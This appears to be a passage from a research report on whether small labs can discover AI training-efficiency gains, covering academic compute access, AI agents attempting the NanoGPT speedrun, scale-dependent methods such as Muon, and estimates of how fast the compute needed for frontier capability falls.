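Many university groups have enough hardware for the less compute-intensive kinds of work. Chen, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact*, collected the types and numbers of chips reported in papers at three leading language-processing conferences. Among papers with usable figures, the median capacity of the largest setup in each paper rose from about 91 TFLOP/s in 2020 to 1,248 in 2025, equivalent to four A100s. Eight of the 23 innovations with hardware figures in Barnett's table used hardware with that 2025 capacity or less.

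Only 11.7 percent of the 2025 papers that gave a chip count used nine or more chips. This figure includes company papers, which tended to report more hardware, so the typical academic setup is probably smaller. About half of the 2025 papers omitted the type of chip, the number of chips, or both.

At 40 percent of their peak speed, four A100s would take about 23 days to perform 10^21 FLOP. A student may not be able to keep them for that long. Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues surveyed 50 academic AI researchers in April 2024 for *$100K or 100 Days* (2024). The typical respondent could use four chips for days at a time, and some could use four for weeks. 85 percent had no budget for cloud computing, and 41 percent could not run one job across several machines on their institution's cluster. The survey was small, recruited partly through social media, and is now more than two years old, but *Who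 Gets to Do Computing Research?* (2026) still cites the same figures.

Data from university computing centers also suggest that researchers have to share chips. *Institutional Research Computing Capabilities in Australia* (2025) reports an average of 355 chips per 1,000 active users in 2024, or about one for every three active users. Most were A100s, and many centers had standardized on four per machine. Researchers at such a center can run a three-day experiment on eight chips, but they may have to wait for a turn.

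Larger experiments usually require outside help. The American workshop report *Envisioning National Resources for Artificial Intelligence Research* (2024) describes researchers who try out methods on their own single-chip workstations, then move to a handful of shared university machines with eight A100s each. Some go on to non-profit clusters with dozens of these machines. Two dozen machines would provide about 60,000 TFLOP/s, slightly more than the hardware used for ZeRO, a method on Barnett's list that is widely used to spread the data structures needed for training a model over many chips.

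Access to shared clusters is uneven. According to *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?*, researchers at the most research-intensive American universities made up about 71 percent of users of the national computing resources from 2014 to 2023 and used about three-quarters of the computing time. When Khandelwal and colleagues ran their survey, Switzerland was planning a shared system with 10,000 H100s for its universities. That is ten times the capacity Barnett projects for the median innovation in 2028, though many groups would share it.

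More hardware does not seem to make research much more influential. Chen and colleagues found that papers backed by ten times the chip capacity ranked only about 3.5 percentile points higher in citations, after accounting for topic, year and other differences. This is indirect evidence, because citations measure attention rather than efficiency gains. But it fits what the speedrun contestants said about ideas.

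### AI agents as experimenters

Labor was the main cost in the speedrun, so automating it could make this kind of research much cheaper. An AI agent, which is a model that can use software tools and act on the results, can edit the training program, start a short run, check the loss and decide whether to keep the change. It can repeat this for days with little human help.

*When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) divides AI research into the work of engineers and the work of scientists. Engineers write code, watch experiments and fix bugs, while scientists come up with hypotheses, design experiments and interpret surprising results. When the experts behind the report met in July 2025, AI systems appeared to help most with engineering. The experts disagreed about how far automation would go.

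Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, published in August 2026, reports 153 runs in which agents using 18 different models attempted a version of the speedrun that counts training steps instead of minutes. Each agent had eight H200 chips, no internet access and a training program that needed 3,290 steps to reach the target loss. The best claimed human result was 2,600 steps. To set a record, an agent had to train the model eight times with fixed random seeds and get an average loss slightly below the target, which made success by luck unlikely.

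The best agent, running Claude Fable 5, got down to 2,726 steps in 8.7 days, closing 82 percent of the gap to the human result. If each step takes the same compute, that is a compute-equivalent gain of about 1.2 over the starting program. Most models did much worse, and GPT-5.5 closed only 8 percent. None of the agents found a fundamentally new method. The successful changes resembled published ones, which the models may have learned about in training. Prime Intellect ran most models at least three times and continued the most promising attempt, so the scores reflect how well an agent does on a good attempt.

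METR set a harder task in its July study by starting its agents from the 78th speedrun record, after people had been improving the program for almost two years. Each of the six models had up to five days and up to $10,000 for computing, including access to 32 H100s. When METR repeated the timings, Claude Opus 4.8 had made training about 1.5 percent faster and GPT-5.5 about 1 percent faster. The apparent gains from the older GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 were noise.

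At METR's estimate of $2,500 per 1 percent, the same $10,000 would have bought about 4 percent from human contestants. The contest's maintainer also judged that only about 60 percent of the speedup from Opus 4.8 and 50 percent of that from GPT-5.5 was worth keeping. Part of the gap between METR's results and Prime Intellect's probably comes from the starting point, since easy improvements are scarcer in a program that people have already spent a long time improving. Prime Intellect also tested newer models.

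The comparison between agents and people depends heavily on the cost of human labor, which is uncertain. METR calculates the budget at which agents stop being better value than people. For Opus 4.8, that budget is $3,300 under the main estimate, but it would be $120 if people can find a 1 percent improvement for $1,000, and $14,400 if they need $10,000 to find one.

Agents save labor partly by using more chips. Experiments made up about 70 to 90 percent of the cost of most of METR's runs, although METR thinks a better setup would waste less. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes an earlier two-week test in which two agents made about 10,000 training runs and used 14,000 chip-hours. They lowered the number of training steps from a human baseline of 2,990 to 2,930. If the chips ran at 40 percent of peak speed, the test used about 2 × 10^22 FLOP, more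 than Barnett's estimates for 25 of the 36 innovations.

Better organization may reduce the compute needed to find an improvement. *AutoScientists* (2026) divided several agents into teams for model design, optimizers and training schedules, and gave them five-minute training runs on one H100. The teams accepted seven changes as improvements in 93 experiments, which would take less than eight hours of chip time. A single agent working on the same code accepted none in 100. The final difference in loss was only about half a percent, and one of the seven accepted changes was just a new measurement of the starting program's noise.

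AI agents do worse when they have no clear number to improve. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, one about the personas that language models adopt and the other about detecting when data no longer resemble what a model learned from. Each agent ran Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 in model credits and separate credits for chips. The researchers who wrote those two papers then graded the results as if reviewing them for a leading conference.

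The agents did all the engineering and ran hundreds of experiments, but the authors rejected both papers, scoring them 1 and 2 out of 6. The agents dropped promising ideas after weak tests on small datasets. One planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. Both left more than half of their model credits unspent, despite repeated feedback from AI reviewers that the work was not good enough. A repeat of one task with GPT-5.6 Sol had similar problems.

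Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew that AI had written the submissions. Neither question was about training efficiency. In efficiency research, an agent can often check a loss or a training time after every change, which it couldn't do in these tasks. That makes efficiency research easier to automate than much other AI research, at least for small adjustments to existing methods.

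There is less evidence that agents can find something like Muon. By April 2026, four speedrun records credited an agent alongside a person, and METR rated the ideas behind all four as shallow or moderate. One of these agents found that one of the program's settings had no effect, a bug people had missed for months. METR cautions that many recent human records were no deeper, so these four cases are weak evidence of a difference between agents and people.

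### How many groups could do this work

Nobody appears to have counted the groups that could find efficiency gains. A group with one server of eight H100s could have run the published experiments behind many of the innovations that needed less compute, and outsiders would find it hard to tell such a server from one used for other research. In language processing alone, Chen and colleagues found 5,360 papers from 2020 to 2025 that reported both the type and number of chips. Many groups wrote several of those papers, and some groups had only one or two chips, but at least hundreds of groups probably have suitable hardware.

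Far fewer groups have shown that they can find algorithmic improvements than can afford the chips to look for them. The speedrun was open to anyone with a few thousand dollars for chips, but it had only 38 successful contributors in two years, and ten of them produced 90 percent of the total speedup. Agents could make more groups capable of this work by doing the coding and routine tests for researchers who have ideas but no engineers, though someone would still have to choose the problem and recognize a result worth pursuing.

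Well-funded companies may gain more from agents than university labs do, because agents use a lot of chip time. Flapping Airplanes could pay for a thousand runs at METR's $10,000 limit with 1 percent of the billion dollars it raised in October. A university group with four shared A100s could do only a few, and would have to choose its experiments more carefully.

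## Whether improvements found on small models hold on large ones

A research group can find a better training method in a few days on one server. A large developer that adopts the method may run it with a million times as much compute, and the gain measured on small models may not predict the gain at that scale. Some gains stay the same as compute rises, others grow, and others shrink until the method performs worse than the one it replaced.

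### How a gain changes with compute

One formula describes all three patterns:

f(C) = f0 × (C/C0)^k

C0 is the compute used in the small test, and f0 is the compute-equivalent gain there. C is the compute the old method would use in the larger run, and f(C) is the new method's gain at that scale. The exponent k is zero if the gain stays constant as compute grows, positive if the gain grows and negative if it shrinks. An improvement is called scale-dependent if its k is not zero.

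Suppose a lab tests two new optimizers at 10^19 FLOP, which takes a little under an hour on eight H100s. Optimizer X has a gain of 1.2 and a k of 0.1. Optimizer Y has a gain of 1.4 and a k of −0.05. At 10^25 FLOP, their gains are:

X: 1.2 × (10^6)^0.1 = 1.2 × 3.98 ≈ 4.8

Y: 1.4 × (10^6)^−0.05 = 1.4 × 0.50 ≈ 0.7

A developer would need about a fifth of the old method's compute with X but 1.4 times as much with Y, so switching to Y would be a mistake. The lab would still have picked Y, because Y did better in its test. X overtakes Y at about 3 × 10^19 FLOP, long before Y loses its advantage over the old method at about 8 × 10^21 FLOP, so the lab would have found that X was better if it had run one more test at ten times the compute.

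The value of k depends on how quickly loss falls under each method. Researchers often fit loss with a power law:

L = E + A × C^(−α)

E is the loss that no amount of training can remove, A is a constant, and α is the rate at which the rest of the loss falls as compute rises. If E is the same for both methods, then k = 1 − α_old/α_new. The gain is therefore constant if both methods have the same α, and it grows with compute if the new method has a larger α.

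Estimating k therefore takes a series of runs at different sizes, and the result is very sensitive to small errors in loss. Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* that a 2 percent change in loss can mean a 40 percent change in the estimated compute. Suppose a lab's tests cover a hundredfold range of compute, and its estimate of the gain is correct at the smallest scale but 40 percent too high at the largest. If the lab extends the trend to a million times more compute, its estimate will be almost four times too high.

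### The transformer's growing advantage

The transformer is the clearest example of a gain that grows with compute. Gundlach and colleagues compared their small transformers with LSTMs, an older type of network, that had 1.6 to 20.5 million parameters. The modern transformer's gain over the LSTM was 7.9 at a loss of 5.3 and 29 at a loss of 4.4, which takes more compute to reach. The fitted α was 0.093 for the transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM, which gives a k of about 0.28. They estimate a gain of about 77 when the curves are extended to the compute that notable models used in 2017.

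The smaller changes made to the transformer since 2017 added much less. Gundlach and colleagues measured four of them together (to the activation function, normalization, position encoding and learning-rate schedule) by building a "Retro" transformer without them. Multiplying the gains measured separately predicted a 3.55-fold improvement from the Retro transformer to the modern one, but the actual improvement was 1.33-fold. They compare measuring the changes separately to testing a Model T engine in a modern car. The engine would run worse there than in a Model T, so the test would exaggerate how much engines have improved.

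The modern version's gain over the Retro transformer barely changed with compute, and Gundlach and colleagues treat it as constant. The gain from AdamW over SGD, a simpler optimizer, also barely changed. But their fitted α for the Retro transformer is 0.089, which would make k about 0.04. That changes the gain by only about a fifth over a hundredfold range of compute, which is easy to miss, but nearly doubles it over a millionfold range.

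Their other scale-dependent improvement is a rule for dividing compute between parameters and training text. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues advised developers to put most of any extra compute into more parameters. Hoffmann and colleagues corrected this in 2022, finding that parameters and text should grow in equal proportion, a rule now called Chinchilla scaling. Gundlach and colleagues derive a formula for the gain from the correction, which is about 1.5 at 10^17 FLOP, almost exactly 1 (no gain) at 10^19 and 3.7 at 1.3 × 10^22. No single k fits that pattern. A lab that compared the two rules between 10^17 and 10^19 FLOP would have seen the gain vanish, and might have dropped the new rule even though it helps at larger scales.

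The online essay *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, revised in February 2026, suggests that the correction took until 2022 because the mistake did little harm until training runs became very large, and because exposing it took a series of massive runs.

Gundlach and colleagues then combine their results at 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, which they take as typical of notable models in 2023. The switch from LSTMs to early transformers gives a 352-fold gain, and the Chinchilla correction gives 3.7-fold. All the other changes together give 2.6-fold, including an assumed twofold gain from mixture-of-experts designs, which contain many sub-networks and use only a few of them for each token. Multiplied together, the gains come to about 3,360-fold. Because the gains multiply, their shares are best compared on a logarithmic scale, where the two scale-dependent changes account for 88 percent of the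 total. At 10^16 FLOP, the same innovations could give a total gain of only about 20-fold.

*Algorithmic progress in language models* estimated the total gain between 2012 and 2023 at about 22,000-fold, so a factor of 6.5 remains unexplained. Better data, better tokenizers or many small innovations could account for it.

### How firm the estimates are

The figure of 3,360 is fragile because it relies on extending the curves by a factor of about 10,000 beyond the largest of these experiments, which used around 10^18 FLOP. When Gundlach and colleagues made the difference between the two α values 25 percent smaller or larger, while keeping the curves matched to the measurements at 10^16 FLOP, the total ranged from 485 to 35,860. The abstract they submitted to ICML, a machine learning conference, gave a total of 6,930, about twice the current one. The finding that two changes account for most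 of the progress is firmer, because it held across the whole 25 percent range.

Poorly chosen settings could also have distorted the comparison. Researchers have spent years learning how to tune transformers of different sizes, but Gundlach and colleagues found very little work on scaling LSTMs, and a better-tuned LSTM might narrow the gap. They ran no experiments on data, tokenizers or mixture-of-experts designs, and their list of innovations stops in 2023. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* objects that Gundlach and colleagues' paper explained a suspiciously large share of the earlier estimate while leaving out methods that let models handle long texts. This objection is weaker against the current version, which leaves more of the estimate unexplained.

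At least one of the gains that Gundlach and colleagues treat as constant may grow with compute. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) cites two papers on mixture-of-experts designs, one estimating a gain of 7 at 10^22 FLOP and the other a gain of 20 at 10^20. The estimates differ widely, but the gain rises with compute in both papers. If that is right, past progress depended on scale even more than Gundlach and colleagues calculate.

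*Rethinking LLM Advancement* came to a similar view in 2025 with simpler tests. Its authors, at the University of Chicago, divided innovations into compute-independent ones, which help about equally at every scale, and compute-dependent ones, which help large models but do little for small ones or even harm them. They relied mainly on published results and tried a few methods on small versions of GPT-2. Layer normalization, rotary position embeddings and FlashAttention together gave a gain of up to 3.5. The compute-dependent methods made the smaller models worse and roughly matched the baseline on the larger ones tested.

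The gain of 3.5 is hard to interpret because FlashAttention reduces running time rather than FLOP. Either the other two methods produced the whole gain, or part of it comes from shorter running time.

Josephson (2025) guesses in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* that compute-dependent methods account for perhaps 99 percent of the cumulative gain in the history of language models. Multi-query attention, for example, saves memory. It seemed to offer little in 2019 because researchers mainly tested it on small models, for which memory was not a problem. It later became important in much larger models such as Google's PaLM. Josephson acknowledges that the team's test model had only about 165 million parameters and that the team did not base most of its classifications on tests at several sizes.

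### Why the starting point matters

When a new method's gains grow with compute, the apparent speed of progress depends on which old method researchers choose for comparison. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* gives a hypothetical case in which developers switched from LSTMs to transformers in 2018 and then changed only the amount of compute. Suppose the transformer's gain over the LSTM is ten times as large at 2025's scale as at 2018's. A study that compared each year's model with an LSTM would find tenfold progress over those seven years, while one that used the 2018 transformer as its reference would find no progress.

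Gundlach and colleagues show the same effect with a series of mixture-of-experts transformers that use more compute each year. The efficiency gain grows by about 63 percent a year when measured against LSTMs, but stays at a factor of 2 when measured against ordinary transformers. Both figures are correct, but neither represents a new method for a developer who already uses mixture-of-experts transformers. A steep trend measured against LSTMs is therefore weak evidence that next year's methods will be much better than today's.

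### Muon, from a contest to a trillion parameters

Muon, the optimizer from the NanoGPT speedrun, shows what can happen to a method between small tests and a very large run. Jordan and colleagues introduced it in 2024. AdamW, the standard optimizer, adjusts each parameter separately, using the history of that parameter's gradient (a number that shows which way to change it). Muon treats all the parameters in a layer's weight matrix together. Linear algebra makes it possible to write the matrix of gradients, G, as a product:

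G = U Σ V^T

U and V contain a set of directions, and Σ contains the strength of the gradient in each. Muon leaves out Σ and changes the parameters in proportion to UV^T, so weak directions get as large a change as strong ones. In practice, Muon applies this to a running average of gradients. Finding U and V exactly would be slow, so it approximates UV^T with a few matrix multiplications. The token input and output layers are usually still trained with AdamW.

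In 2025, the team behind the Kimi models adapted Muon for larger runs by adding weight decay, which shrinks every parameter slightly at each step, and matching the size of Muon's updates to AdamW's. *Towards a Principled Muon under μP* (2026) credits these changes with better performance. The Kimi team reported that Muon was consistently twice as fast as AdamW on models with 400 million to 1.5 billion parameters. Later in 2025, about a year after Muon was used in the contest, the team trained Kimi K2, which has about a trillion parameters, with a further variant called Muon-clip.

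Other researchers doubted that the gain was so large or so steady. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) compared AdamW with ten other optimizers on models with 130 million to 1.2 billion parameters. All four authors are at Stanford, and the work was part of the Marin project. They measured how much training text each optimizer needed to reach the same loss. They found that many earlier studies had used a poorly tuned version of AdamW. In one widely used recipe, they changed only the learning rate, which sets the size of each step, and AdamW became up to twice as fast on a model with 100 million parameters, the same speedup that several new optimizers had claimed.

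No optimizer was more than 1.4 times as fast as a well-tuned AdamW on the smaller models. The speedup from Muon and similar optimizers fell from 1.4 times on the smallest model to 1.1 times on the largest. If training text grows in proportion to parameters, compute rises about 85-fold between those two sizes, and the decline fits a k of about −0.05, the same as for optimizer Y above. Wen and colleagues predict from their fitted curves that Muon would do slightly worse than AdamW on a model with 7 billion parameters trained on 20 tokens per parameter, which takes about 6 × 10^21 FLOP. On the 1.2-billion-parameter model, Muon had a lower loss than AdamW but no better test scores, averaging 66.98 compared with AdamW's 67.15.

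Semenov and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining*, tested models with up to 720 million parameters and also found that the advantage of this type of optimizer shrank with size. In their small tests, though, two other optimizers beat Muon. Wen and colleagues attribute most of this difference to batch size, the amount of text a model processes between updates. Semenov and colleagues used at most 100,000 tokens per batch in their most thorough tests, while Wen and colleagues used at least 400,000. Small batches suit a setup of one to eight H100s, which Semenov and colleagues apparently had. A small lab's hardware can therefore affect which method looks best on small models.

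Qiu and colleagues, at New York University, argue that the shrinking gains come from poor settings. As a model gets wider, its best learning rate and weight decay change, and the right adjustment differs between optimizers. They set the learning rate with a method called μP, which keeps the change in each layer's output per training step about the same at any width, and they reduced weight decay in proportion to width. Muon and two related optimizers, SOAP and Shampoo, then had a gain of about 1.4 over AdamW at every size from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The gains quickly disappeared when the larger models used the smallest model's settings. Adjusting the settings by a rule that works well for AdamW reduced Muon's gain on the largest model to below 1.1.

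Wen and colleagues searched for the settings that needed new values at each model size. For Muon they found only the learning rate, so they did not change its weight decay. At 1.2 billion parameters, they ran a full search only for AdamW. *Factored One-sided Adam-Moment for Practical and Scalable SOAP* (2026) reports that the best weight decay for Muon fell from 0.056 at 124 million parameters to 0.018 at 760 million, a proportionally larger drop than AdamW's, from 0.32 to 0.18. Wen and colleagues may therefore have underestimated Muon on their largest models.

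It is still unclear whether Muon's advantage over AdamW holds at much larger scales. Qiu and colleagues mainly compared optimizers at 20 tokens per parameter, where Muon does well. Wen and colleagues found that SOAP and another optimizer overtook it at eight times as much text per parameter. The largest runs in both studies used thousands of times less compute than the EU's systemic-risk threshold of 10^25 FLOP. Kimi K2's developers trained a very large model with a version of Muon, but nobody appears to have published a comparison with AdamW at that size. The developers presumably expected a gain, since they could have used AdamW, the standard optimizer.

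### The argument that most progress is data

Better data may have mattered more than better methods. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) took a published training recipe and a public dataset for each year from 2019 to 2025. They trained small models on combinations of the two, using between 10^17 and 10^19 FLOP. The recipes ranged from GPT-2's to that of Ai2's OLMo 2. The oldest dataset, OpenWebText, contains about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The newest, UltraFineWeb, comes from a far larger collection of pages, filtered by a program that predicts which text will improve a model.

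Patel and Han compared the models by their scores on ten fairly easy tests. At 10^19 FLOP, the newest data gave a 12.0-fold gain over the oldest, and the newest recipe gave a 3.7-fold gain. The two gains partly overlap. Changing both at once gave a gain of about 15-fold over the six years (1.57-fold a year), less than the roughly 44-fold gain expected from multiplying the two.

Patel and Han doubt that the balance would be the same on large models. A small model can learn only a limited amount, so it benefits from carefully chosen text. A large model can make use of weaker text too, and it needs so much text that strict filtering would force it to reread the same pages dozens of times. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, which Forethought cites, goes further and claims that with enough compute it is best not to filter at all. In the formula, filtering would then have a negative k. Newer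 recipes, on the other hand, include changes that stop very large runs from failing, and those changes help little in a run that takes an hour.

These results do not contradict those of Gundlach and colleagues, who measured loss on a fixed text and did not vary the data, so they could not have seen this kind of gain.

Others had made the argument earlier with less direct evidence. In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, Millidge (2025) thought that changes to design and optimizers, including Muon, were only starting to matter more. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* considers nanochat, a small open project that matched GPT-2 for $73 of computing, compared with about $43,000 in 2019. Its rough guess is that data accounts for a factor of 8 in that 600-fold saving, better learning methods for a factor of 5, and cheaper hardware and more efficient use of it for the rest.

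If Patel and Han are right, a small group working on data may find larger gains than one working on optimizers, but those gains may also be the most likely to shrink in a large run. Their study leaves out reinforcement learning, which they think has produced many of the gains of the past two years. Forethought suspects that the benefits of reinforcement learning grow with scale, because training can reward a model for solving a task only if the model already solves it occasionally. No study has yet measured those benefits across different amounts of compute.

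### Whether small groups can recognize the best methods

Gundlach and colleagues conclude that the most valuable methods may be hard to find without a lot of compute. Some methods could make small models worse and large ones better, and a group that trains only small models would discard them. The Chinchilla correction is close to this, since it gave no improvement at 10^19 FLOP. If most important methods show no benefit in small models, small groups will rarely find them, and compute thresholds that exclude these groups will miss little important work.

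Small experiments can still reveal improvements that grow with scale. The transformer took little compute to develop, and it clearly beat the LSTM even in the smallest comparison by Gundlach and colleagues, although small tests didn't show how large the gain would become. Muon also showed a clear gain in a contest that required little compute, and a company with far more compute then adapted it for larger models. *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, despite its emphasis on scale, notes that researchers may often discover compute-dependent methods in small experiments.

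Josephson reports a similar objection from Tom Davidson, one of the researchers who introduced the compute-equivalent gain. Davidson argues that researchers can extrapolate from small experiments, and that progress has not slowed even though fewer training runs are possible at the frontier. Josephson replies that a "small" experiment at a leading company now uses dozens or hundreds of H100s, which few independent researchers can get.

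Small groups seem able to find many valuable methods but not to tell which of them will matter most. They are at a disadvantage with methods that help only in large models or on many chips, such as ways of saving memory. For new designs and optimizers, a large developer can find out which ones matter most using relatively little compute. Testing a published method once each at 10^19, 10^20, 10^21 and 10^22 FLOP would take about 0.1 percent of the compute in a 10^25 FLOP run. Tuning the settings at each size would take several times more, but still only a small fraction of the compute in that run.

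Forethought draws two policy conclusions from scale-dependence, and both weaken the case for restricting research. If governments cap the size of training runs, methods will improve more slowly than the historical trend suggests, so there is less need to restrict research as well. If developers keep using more compute, gains that grow with scale will become so obvious that restrictions will not hide them for long. At today's scale, for example, even a badly built transformer would easily beat an LSTM.

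*Rethinking LLM Advancement* concludes that governments need ways to understand, anticipate and perhaps guide algorithmic research, because methods whose gains stay constant across scales keep improving models even when hardware is limited.

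## How efficiency gains lower the compute needed for frontier capability

A small lab's method can contribute to a very capable model through adoption or catch-up. In adoption, a developer with a large budget uses the method in its own training runs, and compute thresholds probably cover that developer already. In catch-up, better methods and data from many sources lower the compute that a given ability requires, until a small group, which those thresholds may not cover, can train a model with that ability itself.

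### What each route requires

Adoption is the easier route. The large developer has to learn of the method, whether from a paper, a purchase or a new employee. The method has to work alongside the developer's other methods, and its gain has to hold at the developer's scale. Testing a method costs little compared with what a good one saves. If a run of 10^26 operations costs $70 million, as Heim and Koessler estimate, a method with a compute-equivalent gain of 1.2 saves almost $12 million. The optimizer Muon was used to train a trillion-parameter model about a year after it appeared in a public contest.

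Catching up is harder, because matching a 10^25 FLOP model with 10^21 FLOP takes a 10,000-fold total efficiency gain, so a group depends on the work of many others. Those gains have to hold in small runs as well as large ones, and the methods and data that produce them have to be available outside the companies that developed them. The group also has to pay for reinforcement learning and other training after pretraining, and for the chips to run the finished model. Training on a stronger model's outputs makes all of this easier.

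### How fast the requirement falls

Catch-up progress is the yearly fall in the compute needed to reach a capability that some model already has. The best-known estimate of how fast training becomes more efficient comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models*, which uses 231 models from 2012 to 2023 and their loss on two standard text collections, WikiText and Penn Treebank. The researchers started from a formula that relates loss to a model's parameters (N) and training tokens (D):

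L = A/N^α + B/D^β

"Algorithmic Progress in Language Models" multiplies a model's parameter count (N) and its number of training tokens (D) by factors that grow exponentially with the year, so that a parameter or a token counts for more in a later model. Training compute is proportional to N × D, so the two fitted growth rates add up to the rate at which the required compute falls. The compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved every 8.4 months, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. This is a 2.7-fold fall each year, which later work usually rounds to 3.

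The formula assumes that all developers have equally good methods at any given date, which is plainly false. Anson Ho, who led the study, concedes in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* that this assumption could badly distort the result. One critic estimates that the true growth rate might be up to nine times slower.

A later study with a different method gave a faster rate. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single scale of ability. They related a model's place on that scale, C, to its training compute, F:

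C = k × log F + b

Here k is the amount of ability that extra compute buys, and b is the quality of the methods and data. To estimate k, the team needed sets of models that a developer had trained in the same way with different amounts of compute. It had enough data for only three, Meta's LLaMA, Llama 2 and Llama 3.1, with four models in each. The average k was 0.168. Among the most capable models at each date, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given ability fell each year by a factor of:

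e^(0.297/0.168) ≈ 6

The result depends heavily on k. LLaMA and Llama 2 give yearly factors of 5 and 4, but Llama 3.1 gives 20, and the team could not explain why. With statistical uncertainty included, the range is from 1 (no progress) to 50.

*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gives the highest estimates of how fast the compute needed to reach a given capability falls. It combines Epoch AI's estimates of training compute with scores on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks, for models from 2023 to 2025. At each of a series of score levels, it fits a line through the models that reached that level with less compute than any earlier model. On the median line, the compute needed falls 16-fold a year. An average that gives more weight to the levels with better data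 is about 60-fold.

Those lines rest on a handful of models each, and the rates for separate levels range from about 2-fold to 30,000-fold a year. Errors also tend to push the rate up, because a model whose compute MIRI underestimates is likely to set a false record. Even accurate figures can mislead. xAI's Grok 3 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out about a week apart with similar scores, and Claude seems to have used about a tenth of the compute, but algorithms did not become ten times more efficient that week. In a similar example from Epoch AI, GPT-5 followed xAI's Grok 4 by about a month, performed similarly and used about a fifth of the compute. A line through those two models would show the compute needed falling by a factor of 5^12, or about 244 million, in a year.

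MIRI's best guess is 20, with an 80 percent interval from 2 to 200. After looking at all of these estimates, Ho's best guess is 10, with an 80 percent interval from 2 to 50, though he suggests that his guess could easily change.

### Why the estimates differ

The 2024 study measures the compute needed to reach a given loss on ordinary text, while the two later studies use a given test score. Loss may not reflect improvements in skills such as mathematics and programming, so some of the faster progress measured with test scores is real. Some of it probably comes from training towards the tests, which Epoch AI considers a reason to be slightly more skeptical of the high estimates.

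Distillation accounts for another part of the difference. Ho and colleagues excluded distilled models because a distilled model's compute count omits the compute used to train the stronger model it learned from. MIRI included them, arguing that developers will normally use existing models to help train later ones. A small group that wants to catch up can use a stronger model's outputs, so the rate for catch-up should include distillation. The rate for frontier development should exclude it, because a developer trying to build the most capable model has no stronger model to copy. Distillation reduces the compute needed for existing abilities, but as Epoch AI points out, it doesn't let that developer reach new ones with the same compute.

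The 2024 study also covers only pretraining. Test scores reflect later training as well, but MIRI mostly counted only pretraining compute. It believes this leaves out less than 10 percent of training compute for most of the models it studied, with exceptions such as Grok 4.

None of the three main estimates counts the compute a model uses while answering. Reasoning models work through a problem at length before they reply, and MIRI used their scores at the highest setting. A recent model can therefore appear to need little training compute partly because it uses a lot of compute to answer. Epoch AI lists an estimate that early reasoning models brought a roughly tenfold efficiency gain on two difficult tests. MIRI replies that running costs are too small to stop someone who wants to do harm, and cites an experiment in which a successful cyber exploit cost about $24. That may be true of a single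 exploit, but a research program that needs thousands of long attempts would cost far more.

Prices are a poor substitute for any of these estimates. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), the price of using a model with a given ability has fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 per year, depending on the test. Cheaper hardware and changes in pricing explain part of this. Developers also use more compute in training to make models cheaper to run, and 10 to 100 times as much training compute can cut running costs tenfold. Anyone who assumed that the compute needed for training was falling as fast as prices would expect small groups to catch up much too soon.

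MIRI's definition best fits the question of when a small group could match an existing model, but its numbers are the least reliable. The estimate that efficiency improves threefold a year is probably too low, because it leaves out distillation and post-training.

### From 10^25 to 10^21 FLOP

If the required compute falls by a factor of r each year, the time it takes to fall from 10^25 to 10^21 FLOP is:

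years = log(10^25/10^21) / log(r) = 4 / log10(r)

The table also gives the time to reach 10^23 FLOP, about a year's work for eight H100s.

| Yearly fall | Source | Years to 10^23 FLOP | Years to 10^21 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | *Algorithmic progress in language models* | 4.2 | 8.4 |
| 6-fold | Ho and colleagues | 2.6 | 5.1 |
| 10-fold | Epoch AI, best guess | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| 16-fold | MIRI, median | 1.7 | 3.3 |
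| 60-fold | MIRI, weighted average | 1.1 | 2.25 |

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2025) describes GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, as probably the first model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. Starting from that figure, a group could match GPT-4 with 10^21 FLOP by roughly the middle of 2025 if the compute needed fell 60-fold a year, the summer of 2026 at 16-fold, the spring of 2028 at 6-fold and the summer of 2031 at 3-fold. MIRI's own data suggest a slower fall at GPT-4's level than its headline figures. Its trend line for the compute needed to score about as well as GPT-4 falls 8.6-fold a year between March 2023 and July 2025, or roughly 150-fold in total. That would have brought the requirement down to about 10^23 FLOP, still a hundred times too much for a four-day run on one server.

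If algorithmic efficiency improves 6-fold a year, a single method with a compute-equivalent gain of 1.2 equals about 37 days of progress, a gain of 2 equals four to five months, and a gain of 10 equals about 15 months. A small lab that publishes a typical optimizer improvement therefore moves progress forward by weeks, or by less if someone else would soon have found it or if it overlaps with other methods.

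All of these times depend on the assumption that the requirement falls at the same rate at every scale, which may well be wrong. Ho and colleagues warn that it might fall faster at 10^25 FLOP than at 10^21, but they didn't have enough data to check. In the small models that Gundlach and colleagues trained, efficiency gains were so much smaller that progress at 10^16 FLOP may have been slower than progress in hardware. *Algorithmic progress in language models* also cautions that its trend is not compelling evidence that extremely small models can match much larger ones, and no comparison in its data shows a gain as large as 10,000-fold.

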